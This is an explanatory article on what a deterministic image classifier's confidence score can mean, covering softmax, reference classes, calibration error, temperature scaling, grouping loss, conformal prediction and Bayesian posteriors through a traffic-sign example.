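# What "confidence" in a deterministic image classifier's output can mean

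## How can a classifier that always gives the same answer be uncertain?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as types of road sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic with constants called weights. Training adjusts these weights using a large collection of labelled pictures. Along with the label, a classifier usually reports a number between 0 and 1, which people commonly read as a degree of confidence, so "stop sign, 0.95" sounds like a statement of probability.

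After training, the classifier's weights are fixed, so the same picture always produces the same label and the same confidence score. A probability normally describes something that could have turned out differently, and here nothing could. A claim of 95% confidence is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what varies. Several things could be treated as varying, and they can give quite different figures for the same picture.

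The running example is a traffic-sign classifier in a car. The car's camera photographs a sign at a junction, and the classifier outputs "stop sign, 0.95".

### From pixels to a score

The photograph reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each of which is three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The network turns the grid into one number for each label on its list. These numbers are the logits. A logit can have any size and either sign, and a higher one counts in favour of its label. A last step, the softmax function, raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

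pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

With three labels and some invented logits, the sum looks like this.

| Label | Logit z | exp(z) | Softmax value p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 5.0 | 148.4 | 0.948 |
| Give way | 1.7 | 5.5 | 0.035 |
| Speed limit | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.017 |

The predicted label is the one with the largest softmax value. That value, 0.95 after rounding, is the confidence score.

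Softmax guarantees only that its outputs have the form of probabilities, meaning that they are positive and add up to 1. Dividing the three logits by 2 beforehand lowers the score to 0.75 without changing the label. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the score unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The score therefore doesn't reflect the logits' overall level. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, using two pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories. The network scored an easy picture at 1.0 and a picture that it got wrong at 0.998, although it had ranked the true label of the second picture only 27th. The logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials differed much more, at 32.49 for the easy picture and 14.08 for the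 other.

The example shows that softmax discards something that distinguished the two pictures. It does not show that the score is wrong, because even if answers scored 0.998 were right exactly 99.8% of the time, some would still be wrong, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration. Nothing in the softmax formula ties what remains to a rate of success, so someone has to compare a score of 0.95 with events outside the network to find out what it means.

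### Running the same picture again

Tossing a coin many times shows what a 50% chance of heads means. Running the photograph of the sign through the network a thousand times doesn't do the same for the classifier's 95%, because the output is "stop sign, 0.95" every time. The classifier is either right in all thousand runs or wrong in all of them, so 95% can't be how often it is right across those runs.

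In *Scene Uncertainty and the Wellington Posterior of Deterministic Image Classifiers*, Tsuei, Golatkar and Soatto (2021) note that a person asked "are you sure?" will look again or take another picture, while a network given the same picture returns the same answer, correct or not. They argue that before anyone can measure the network's uncertainty, someone has to specify "with respect to what variability" it is uncertain.

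Strict determinism has exceptions. Computers keep most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can alter the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a training run that outsiders can audit, therefore distinguishes determinism, meaning the same result every time on one machine, from bit-for-bit reproducibility across machines. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) ran 1,000 pictures through a small image classifier on the same chip, using two different sets of software for the arithmetic. Every output differed in its last digits, but no predicted label changed. When they converted the network to 8-bit whole numbers, even the last digits agreed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability Testing of Medical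 Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* that a rounding difference can change a label only when the top two classes nearly tie. In the stop-sign example, the top two logits are 3.3 apart, too far for rounding to change the label.

Vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text, can vary more because they may draw their words at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and setting it to zero should remove it. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify the same 625 pictures 31 times at temperature zero. Its accuracy still shifted slightly from run to run, while three open models gave the same results every time. Models that generate a hidden chain of reasoning before they answer can vary further, since the reasoning is also drawn at random. In *A Deterministic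 Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), five identical rounds of requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accuracies that differed by up to 7 percentage points.

This variation between runs is different from doubt about whether the sign is really a stop sign. An engineer could make every answer repeat exactly by fixing the order of the additions and the random draws, and would still know no more about the sign. Consistent answers can also be wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports tests in which two models gave their most frequent answer in about 93% of repeats, with an average accuracy of about 18%.

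### Where chance enters

Tsuei and colleagues describe a classification as a chain:

label → scene → image → output → predicted label

The scene is the part of the physical world that the image shows, with its objects and their true labels. The step from label to scene is random because many scenes fit the label "stop sign", from a new sign on a city corner to a faded one on a farm track. The step from scene to image is also random. The same sign on the same corner yields different images depending on nuisance conditions, which change the image of a scene without changing its label, such as the viewpoint, the light, a branch across the sign or noise in the camera's sensor. The network then calculates an output from the image, and the label with the largest output value becomes the predicted label. Both of these steps are fixed calculations, so all the randomness in the chain arises before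 the image exists.

The question "how sure are we, given this image?" is easy to misread, because once the image is given, the predicted label has a probability of 1 and every other prediction has a probability of 0. Tsuei and colleagues remark that "there are no cats in images, only pixels", and the same is true of stop signs, so the uncertainty is about what was in the scene.

Anyone using the classifier also has to work backwards along the chain, from an image to a label, and more than one scene could have produced the image. From far enough away, a stop sign and a no-entry sign, both red with white markings, may produce the same blur of pixels. Training is another source of chance, outside the chain. It usually starts from random weights and uses one particular collection of pictures, so a second training run would have produced a different network, and perhaps a different answer for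 the same photograph.

### One case, many groups

Philosophers of probability call this difficulty the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to find the probability of an individual event, one must first place it in a suitable reference class. The event may belong to many such classes, "from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in Höltgen 2026, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*). Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that the problem affects more than frequentism, the view that probabilities are relative frequencies. Versions of it also affect accounts that treat probability as a count of equally possible outcomes, a logical relation, a physical tendency or a degree of belief. If Hájek is right, calling "0.95" a degree of belief does not by itself avoid the problem.

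Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, retell a standard example. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of those attending were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% for a person at the rodeo, 10% for a Scout and 33% for a Canadian, and there are no data on other Canadian Scouts. But these counts happen to determine whether Alfred paid. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, and only ten people paid, so someone who paid must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Only Alfred is both, so the probability that he failed to pay, given all the counts, is zero.

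The sign at the junction raises the same problem as Alfred's case. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of the test images it scores near 0.95, 80% of the test images taken at dusk, and 88% of the test images in which the sign is partly hidden. This photograph shows a half-hidden sign at dusk, and the test set has only three others like it. Each percentage is a correct frequency for its own reference population (the set of cases it counts, with their relative weights), but none is obviously the probability for this photograph.

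Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks whether a probability for one individual exists at all. When Angelina Jolie wrote about her preventive mastectomy, she said her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. That figure could be a fact about Jolie or about women who carry the same faulty gene, and Dawid calls accounts of probability "individualist" or "groupist" according to which of these they take as basic. To estimate the risk that one customer, Sam, will die within a year, an insurer chooses variables such as age, sex and smoking, and looks up the death rate among people who match Sam on them. Other variables would give another rate. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate settles at a fixed value, which he calls the "deep" risk, as the description becomes more detailed. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the group of matching people shrinks until only Sam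 is left. Even a coin toss might be fully predictable to someone who knew the position of every molecule, and its deep probability would then be 0 or 1. For a deterministic classifier, specifying the image and its scene is enough to make the probability that the prediction is right either 0 or 1.

Höltgen takes a more relaxed view, holding that there was never a true figure to find. Every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone decides which features of a situation to keep, which Höltgen calls constructing an abstraction, and then applies a predictor that turns those features into a number. Jolie's doctors presumably kept "woman with this mutation" and looked up the risk in a table. Even the odds at a casino depend on a decision to consider the symmetry of the dice and ignore other features, such as the croupier's name. In Höltgen's view, Jolie was entitled to treat 87%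 as her own risk as long as she understood that the figure was constructed and depended on a model. The reference class problem then becomes a practical choice between methods. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, which roughly means that their probabilities match how often the outcome occurs in those cases, and one picks a method expected to be calibrated on the sets that matter.

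This partly helps with the stop sign. The pixels are the abstraction, the network is the predictor, and 0.95 counts as a probability without further argument. How good a probability it is depends on which set of cases matters, and a manufacturer with 100,000 cars on the road cares about a different set from a passenger at one junction. Höltgen grants that someone who faces only a few high-stakes decisions can't expect calibration on so small a set, although a good record still gives some reason to trust the next prediction. Roth and Tolbert similarly find that a disagreement between two models can be checked over many cases but not in a single one. If the models disagree about many cases, those cases form their own reference class, and the outcomes there will contradict at least one of the models, which its makers can then correct.

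### Four candidates

Another of Dawid's examples closely resembles the classifier's situation. A student named Karl is about to sit a statistics examination. Karl's risk of failing could be the rate at which Karl fails examinations in general, the rate at which other students fail this one, or, if the rules allow repeats, the rate at which Karl would fail this one over many attempts. All of these are reasonable, and they usually differ. If the network takes Karl's place and the scene takes the examination's, the corresponding figures are the network's error rate over many scenes, the error rate of other networks on this scene, and the network's error rate over many images of this scene. Karl knows which examination it is, but the identity of the scene in a photograph can be in doubt, which adds a fourth candidate.

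| What varies | Does the truth vary? | Does the classifier's output vary? | What "stop sign, 95%" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the test population | Yes | Yes | Of the test images with a score of 0.95, 95% receive the correct label |
| Scenes that could lie behind this image | Yes | No | Of the scenes that could have produced these pixels, weighted by how common they are, 95% contain a stop sign |
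| Retrained models | No | Yes | Of the networks that the same training procedure could have produced, 95% label this image "stop sign" |
| Images of the same scene | No | Yes | Of the images that this scene could have produced, 95% receive the label "stop sign" |

Tsuei and colleagues sort existing methods in much the same way, by what each one measures uncertainty with respect to. Their own proposal, the Wellington Posterior, is the distribution of a classifier's outputs over images of the same scene. They list noise in the camera's pixels separately, but it is the special case in which nothing else about the view changes.

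A more familiar vocabulary divides uncertainty into epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric, which comes from chance in the world. The meanings of these terms are disputed, but we can avoid the dispute by saying what varies. For example, *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, one that gives an event a probability of 0 and one that gives it 1. This learner has the maximum epistemic uncertainty if the term means disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but rather little if it means how many hypotheses survive.

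What a confidence figure can be evidence for depends on whether the right answer varies across the cases counted or only the output does. Across retrained models, or across images of one scene, the right answer stays the same, so 95% measures how often the answers agree, and they can agree on a mistake. If stickers make a no-entry sign look enough like a stop sign that every retrained network labels it "stop sign" from every angle, both agreement rates reach 100% and the label is still wrong. The networks can also agree when the image is ambiguous. Every network might label the distant smudge of red and white "stop sign" even if only 60% of the scenes that could have produced it contain stop signs and the other 40% contain no-entry signs. Comparing the networks' answers would not reveal that 40%.

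## What does a calibrated confidence score say, and about which images?

Engineers usually give "stop sign, 0.95" a meaning by checking the classifier's accuracy on a test population. They run labelled photographs that were not used in training through the network, pick out those that scored about 0.95, and count the correct answers. If 95% are correct, and every other score also matches its success rate, the classifier is calibrated on that population.

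Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence score. The probability refers to drawing an image, along with its true label, at random from the population. The network stays fixed, and the same network can be well calibrated on one population and badly calibrated on another.

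The formula concerns only the winning label, so its full name is top-label calibration. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, set out two stricter conditions. Classwise calibration applies the same test to each label's softmax value Sₖ:

P(Y = k | Sₖ = s) = s, for every label k

Among all images for which "give way" has a softmax value of 0.035, for example, 3.5% should show a give-way sign. Joint calibration requires each label's frequency to match its softmax value among images that share the entire list of softmax values. This version is the most informative, but it is also the hardest to check because, with hundreds of labels, hardly any two images share the same list.

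Most published measurements therefore concern the top label and can hide differences between labels. Suppose a classifier is right 99% of the time when it predicts "stop sign" at 0.95, and 91% of the time when it predicts "give way" at 0.95. If it makes the two predictions equally often, it is right 95% of the time across both, so it passes the top-label test at that score.

### Measuring the error

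Scores vary continuously, so few test images have a score of exactly 0.95. The standard remedy is to sort the images into bins of similar score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the images:

ECE = Σ (images in bin / all images) × |accuracy − average score|

Here is the sum for an invented test of 1,000 sign images. For simplicity, all the images in a bin have the same score.

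| Score | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 222 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.95 | 600 | 552 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.018 |
| All | 1,000 | 829 | 0.829 | | **0.041** |

The ECE is 0.041. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.06 here.

ECE has well-known weaknesses. Its value depends on where the bins begin and end, and overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. A low ECE also doesn't make the scores useful. A classifier that gave every one of these images a score of 0.829 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

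*Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) adds an objection that matters more for safety. ECE treats a gap of a given size the same at every score, although the gap is far more serious at scores near 1. In the table, the 0.95 bin has the smallest gap, but the classifier makes 48 errors there, 60% more than the 30 a calibrated classifier would make. In the 0.60 bin it makes 45 errors, only about 13% more than the expected 40.

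Their alternative, the calibrated size ratio, adds up 1/(1 − score) over the wrong answers and divides the sum by the number of images. For the table, the ratio is (45/0.4 + 78/0.2 + 48/0.05)/1,000, or about 1.46, so a calibrated classifier would need a test set 1.46 times as large to produce these errors. The ratio is sensitive by design, and a single error scored at 0.9999 would add 10 to it in a test of 1,000 images. A mislabeled test image could have the same effect as a mistake by the network.

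### Temperature scaling

The most common fix for miscalibration leaves the network unchanged and divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A T above 1 lowers the confidence scores and a T below 1 raises them. As with the halved logits earlier, the predicted label never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

The engineer chooses the value of T that minimises the negative log likelihood on a held-out set of labelled images. The negative log likelihood is the sum over images of −ln(softmax value of the true label). Each image's term is small when the true label has a high softmax value and grows without limit as that value approaches zero.

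To see how the choice works, suppose 100 held-out images have exactly the three logits from the stop-sign example (5.0, 1.7 and 1.0), and that 80 of them show stop signs and 20 show give-way signs.

- With T = 1, "stop sign" scores 0.95. Each stop sign adds a penalty of 0.05 and each give-way sign adds 3.35, for a total of about 71.
- With T = 2, "stop sign" scores 0.75. The penalties are 0.28 and 1.93, for a total of about 61.
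- The lowest total, about 60, comes near T = 1.66, where "stop sign" scores 0.82.

The new score is close to the 80% success rate but doesn't match it exactly, because one number has to fit the values of all three labels. In practice that number also has to fit every image in the held-out set, including those whose scores were already about right.

Guo and colleagues made the method popular in 2017, when they reported that image classifiers of the time were mostly overconfident, with ECEs typically between 4% and 10%. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its scores, but the higher scores aren't justified on new images. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error. A more flexible method, which adjusted thousands of numbers, overfitted the held-out set and left some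 networks worse calibrated than before.

### Current models and unfamiliar images

Image classifiers can no longer be assumed to be overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and found that the newer ones were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average score was about 77%. Temperature scaling corrected most of the underconfidence.

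Vision-language models can classify pictures into categories they weren't specifically trained on. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.43% for such a model across ten sets of fine-grained categories, ranging from 1.60% to 9.12%. Because the range is so wide, an engineer can infer little from the average about the ECE on a new set of categories.

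These figures come from images fairly similar to those used for training and calibration. Under distribution shift, when the images differ systematically from those, calibration errors can be much larger. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 55% for networks trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same categories. A correction designed for such shifts often reduced the ECE to below 15%, which is still large for a safety-critical system.

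Ordinary temperature scaling may not help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers for satellite images under simulated cloud, some built on networks pretrained on satellite data and others on general-purpose networks. A temperature fitted on clean images made calibration slightly worse in both groups.

| Source | Classifier and images | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
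| Guo and colleagues | 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision Transformer (older), ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt (newer), ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | Satellite-pretrained networks, simulated cloud | 40.0% | 40.3% |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | General-purpose networks, simulated cloud | 24.1% | 25.1% |

Hekler and colleagues found that as they corrupted ImageNet pictures more severely with noise, blur, snow and so on, the newer classifiers they tested became less accurate but better calibrated. Such shifts tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy, and these classifiers began underconfident, so the two errors partly cancelled. Temperature scaling removed the initial underconfidence, so it no longer offset the effect of the shift. For a classifier called EVA, scaling raised the ECE by 3.4 percentage points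 at the worst level of corruption. The improvement under shift did not carry over to medical images. When the team fine-tuned classifiers on photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the photographs, calibration error rose along with classification error, as it had in older work.

The broadest recent comparison is somewhat more encouraging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with realistic shifts such as a new hospital scanner or a new region for wildlife cameras. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, it also helped to add unrelated pictures of textures to the held-out set before fitting the temperature, about a tenth as many as the set already contained. The improvement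 under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, so an engineer has to decide which population matters more. That depends on how often the car will meet unfamiliar conditions, which the calibration data doesn't show.

### Two kinds of image with the same score

Even when calibration is perfect and the population is the right one, the score can be badly wrong as a probability for one image. For example, a classifier might give 200 test images a score of 0.90. Half are clear, and it labels 99 of those 100 correctly. The other half are foggy, and it labels 81 correctly. It is right on 180 of the 200, or 90%, so this bin adds nothing to the ECE. Yet the error rate is 1% for the clear images and 19% for the foggy ones, and a braking system that receives only the score cannot treat them differently.

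A correction that uses only the score can't separate the two groups, because it gives every image scored 0.90 the same new score. Temperature scaling uses all the logits, so it may give two of these images different new scores if their lower logits differ. But it has only one parameter, and the fitting procedure doesn't tune that parameter to account for fog.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues study this problem under the name of grouping loss. Their starting point is a known decomposition of a classifier's average error, which is easiest to follow with squared error. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and average the squared difference between the score and the outcome. For the 200 images this comes to 0.0900, which splits into three parts:

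| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | (0.90 − 0.90)² | 0 |
| Grouping loss | average of (0.99 − 0.90)² and (0.81 − 0.90)² | 0.0081 |
| Irreducible loss | average of 0.99 × 0.01 and 0.81 × 0.19 | 0.0819 |

Grouping loss is the variance of the true success probability among images with the same score. The irreducible part of the loss would remain even if the classifier gave 0.99 to the clear images and 0.81 to the foggy ones. But suppose half the foggy images show light mist, with a 95% success rate, and half show dense fog, with a 67% success rate. The average is still 81%, but some of the loss that looked irreducible was grouping loss. Any particular way of dividing the images therefore gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss.

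To measure that bound, Perez-Lebel and colleagues needed groups of images that nobody had named in advance. They took the output of each network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that summarises the image. Within each score bin, they used a decision tree to divide the images into regions where accuracy seemed to differ. They chose the regions using half of the images and measured accuracy on the other half. They then subtracted the variation that chance and the width of the bins would produce.

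Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet categories. For a small version of ConvNeXt, recalibration cut the calibration loss from 0.017 to 0.000, making the network perfectly calibrated by the usual test, but the lower bound on grouping loss rose from 0.036 to 0.039. The square root of 0.039 is about 0.20, so the success rates of different regions typically differed from the score their images shared by about 20 percentage points.

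On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the bound for the same network was only 0.002. Estimates for several other networks were slightly negative, which the true quantity cannot be, so a value this small is hard to distinguish from estimation error. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the fog problem is mild on familiar data, because the method gives no upper bound and a decision tree can miss a small group. The results for corrupted images also suggest that a mixed test set can hide the problem. The bound for a large ConvNeXt was 0.030 when every picture had artificial snow, but 0.016 when the pictures had a random mixture of 19 corruptions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suspect that the effects of different corruptions offset one another.

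### Sets of labels with a fixed success rate

Conformal prediction avoids the question of whether the score is a good probability. It replaces the single label with a set of labels, and it makes the set large enough to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Statisticians call that rate coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the split version, which works with any trained model. For a sign classifier and a target of 90%, the steps could be:

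1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, subtract the softmax value of its true label from 1. Call the result the image's misfit.
3. Sort the misfits and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. (In general, with n images and a permitted error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new image, output every label whose misfit is no greater than the threshold.

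If the threshold is 0.80, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.20. The photograph at the junction gets the set {stop sign}. A blurred photograph with 0.55 for "stop sign" and 0.40 for "no entry" gets both labels.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its misfit for the true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a sorted list with the other 999. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 900, in which case the set contains the true label. This proof assumes nothing about the network. Bad scores make the sets larger and less useful, but they don't lower the coverage.

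The 90% is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it holds on average over draws of the calibration images and the new image together. As before, the average can hide worse results on foggy images. If half the images are foggy, the sets can contain the true label for 99% of the clear images and 81% of the foggy ones and still meet the target. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for everyone else.

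### Why video frames break the proof

The step about equally likely places depends on exchangeability. A sequence of cases is exchangeable if shuffling it would leave its probability distribution unchanged, as with cards from a well-mixed deck. Images drawn independently from one population are exchangeable, but neighbouring frames of a video aren't, because each frame closely resembles the ones before and after it.

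Suppose an engineer takes all 999 calibration images from a single short drive past three signs, with 333 frames of each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all frames of one sign have nearly the same misfit. The images then amount to only three independent cases, and the 900th smallest misfit belongs to the hardest sign. A fourth sign has a one in four chance of being harder than the other three, in which case the set will omit its true label, so coverage is 75% instead of 90%.

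The errors also occur together, since the sets are wrong for either all the frames of the fourth sign or none. This wouldn't happen with exchangeable data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version of conformal prediction in which each new case joins the calibration data once its true label is known, and errors at different times are independent. At 90% coverage, the probability of ten misses in a row would then be one in ten billion, whereas on a video of one difficult sign they could occur in a third of a second.

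The remedy is to count signs or videos rather than frames. *CHAMP* (2024), which predicts human poses from video, uses long sequences from different videos as its cases to reduce the dependence. *CAPTURE* (2026), on finding moments in videos, draws one query at random from each video. Its guarantee therefore applies to one query drawn the same way from a new video, and holds even if errors within a video are related. A carmaker using this method would need 999 different signs, with one random frame of each. The 90% would apply to a random frame of a new sign, but the carmaker still wouldn't know how often the sets fail throughout a car's entire approach to a sign.

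### Can the guarantee hold for every image?

A passenger at one junction would prefer a conditional guarantee, under which the set has a 90% chance of containing the true label given this particular image. Barber and colleagues define it as

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x and every distribution

where X is the image, C(X) is the set and α is the permitted error rate. Earlier work by Vovk, and by Lei and Wasserman, had shown that no useful method can achieve this. The difficulty is that a detailed photograph practically never recurs, so the calibration data contain no other case with exactly these pixels. Without some assumption that similar images tend to have similar labels, nothing rules out an abrupt exception at this very image.

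Barber and colleagues state the result for numerical outcomes, such as a change in blood pressure, where the prediction intervals would need infinite expected length. The same reasoning applies to sign types. Any label might be the true one in a tiny region that the calibration data missed, so every label, however implausible, would have to appear in the prediction set at least 90% of the time.

A weaker requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99% coverage overall. Only 1% of all cases are then errors, so even if every error fell in one group of the minimum size, that group's error rate would be 10%. Aiming for 99% makes the sets much larger, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method is essentially better than this kind of solution, measured by the expected length of the intervals.

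These results concern guarantees for all groups at once, including arbitrary collections of images. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead gives guarantees for groups that the engineer chooses beforehand. If the groups don't overlap, the engineer can run split conformal prediction separately in each, with one threshold for clear images and another for foggy ones. The paper's method also handles overlapping groups, such as fog and dusk. It fits a threshold that depends on which groups an image belongs to. The method includes the new image in this fit by trying possible values for its unknown misfit. Coverage is then at least 90% in every chosen group.

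The same method can also guarantee coverage when the mix of images changes. If coverage is at least 90% in fog and at least 90% in clear weather, it stays at least 90% when the share of foggy images rises from a tenth to a half. More generally, the user specifies a family of ways to reweight the population, and the guarantee holds for all of them.

Part of the cost is data. In the basic version of the method, and under a mild technical condition, coverage in a group can exceed the target by up to

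number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of the population)

With 10 groups, the smallest containing 5% of images, and n = 999, the excess over 90% could be as much as 20 percentage points. Coverage can't pass 100%, so a bound this loose doesn't rule out needlessly large sets. With n = 9,999, the excess is at most 2 points. A randomised version achieves exactly 90%, but it can give the same image different sets on different runs, which may not suit an engineer who chose a deterministic classifier. The method also needs extra computation for each new image, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction computes its threshold once.

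The engineer has to anticipate fog and be able to recognise it from the input. The 90% is still an average within the foggy group, so accuracy can be lower in dense fog than in mist. The guarantee for shifts covers changes in the mix of images, but only if the probability of each label given the image stays the same. That condition fails if stop signs become rarer among the objects that produce a particular red-and-white blur, even though the blurred photographs look the same.

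## What if the doubt is about which scene produced the image?

A passenger who doubts the output "stop sign, 0.95" may suspect that some other sign produced the photograph. To put a number on that suspicion, one has to count the scenes that could have produced these exact pixels, whatever sign they contain. It is easy to count all the scenes that contain a stop sign by mistake.

The classifier's hit rate, P(predicted label | true label), is the fraction of the stop-sign scenes that it labels "stop sign". Tsuei and colleagues set this figure aside because it describes the classifier's record on other stop signs, while the question is about the scene in this photograph. The hit rate is also conditional on the scene containing a stop sign, which is what is in doubt.

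### Hit rate and predictive value

Suppose the classifier labels 95% of stop signs "stop sign" (its sensitivity) and gives 95% of other signs some other label (its specificity). The share of "stop sign" outputs that are correct then depends on how common stop signs are. Here are the counts for 10,000 images.

| | Half the signs are stop signs | 1 sign in 100 is a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 5,000 | 100 |
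| Stop signs labelled "stop sign" | 4,750 | 95 |
| Other signs labelled "stop sign" | 250 | 495 |
| Chance that "stop sign" is right | **95%** | **16%** |

The last row is the predictive value, P(true label | predicted label). Bayes' rule gives it directly. For the right-hand column,

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The network is identical in both columns. In the second, other signs are so common that 5% of them far outnumber the stop signs.

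Predictive value still lumps together every image that received the label "stop sign", from sharp close-ups to distant smudges. The passenger wants P(true label | image), the posterior probability of the label given all the pixels. Bayes' rule has the same form here:

P(stop sign | image) = P(image | stop sign) × P(stop sign) / P(image)

P(image | stop sign) is the chance that a randomly chosen stop-sign scene would produce this image. P(stop sign), the prior, is the share of all scenes that contain a stop sign.

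### Many scenes behind one image

The image is fixed in this calculation, so the label and score are fixed too, and only the correct label varies. Tsuei and colleagues give the example of an image that could show a person standing in a room or in front of a picture of one. The label "person" is right either way, but "bedroom" is right only if the room is real. They also mention the filming of *The Lord of the Rings*, which made some adult actors look as short as children. A classifier that labelled one of them "child" would be wrong, although a real child could have produced much the same pixels. A car's classifier might face the same problem with a stop sign printed on a billboard.

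Infinitely many scenes could produce any given image, so the answer depends on how they are weighted. Suppose stop signs and no-entry signs are equally likely to produce the distant red and white smudge from earlier. The pixels then can't help distinguish the two, and the probability of each sign depends only on the prior. If there are six stop signs for every four no-entry signs, the probability of a stop sign is 60%. If the car enters a region with one stop sign for every nine no-entry signs, that probability falls to 10%, but the network's output for the same pixels stays the same.

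An engineer who knows both sets of shares can correct for this by multiplying each label's softmax value by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescaling the values to add up to 1. If the network gave the smudge 0.6 and 0.4, the new values are 0.6 × (0.1/0.6) = 0.1 and 0.4 × (0.9/0.4) = 0.9. The correction assumes that the old values were right for the old region and that each type of sign looks the same in photographs from both regions.

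The shares have to come from outside the photograph. Counting signs along the road would give the shares for ordinary signs, but the share for a printed billboard or a film set is much harder to estimate. Tsuei and colleagues call the distribution of scenes "unknown and arguably unknowable".

### What training on labels can supply

A network can absorb a prior from its training data. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, the same logarithmic penalty that temperature scaling uses, averaged over the training images. Suppose the smudge turned up many times in training, 60% of the time with the label "stop sign" and 40% with "no entry". If the network gives "stop sign" a value of q, its average penalty is

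−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The expected cross-entropy is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.673 at q = 0.6 and 1.229 at q = 0.95, with its minimum at exactly q = 0.6. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that, for any set of label frequencies, the prediction that equals them has the lowest expected cross-entropy.

For the softmax values to approximate the posterior in practice, the labels must also correctly record what was in the scenes, and the training scenes must occur in the same proportions as the scenes the car will encounter. The network must be flexible enough to represent the right probabilities and have enough data to learn them. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) tested these last two requirements on an artificial problem whose true probabilities were known. Networks with only one or two hidden units were underconfident, even with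 20,000 examples. Wider networks fixed this, but with 200 examples they could almost memorise the data and became overconfident.

Tsuei and colleagues reject reading softmax values as a posterior because the Bayesian posterior does not minimise the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training set. A detailed photograph appears in that set once, with one label, so giving that label a value of 1 minimises the loss on it, however ambiguous the photograph is. The value 0.6 minimises the expected loss over the whole population, which nobody can compute.

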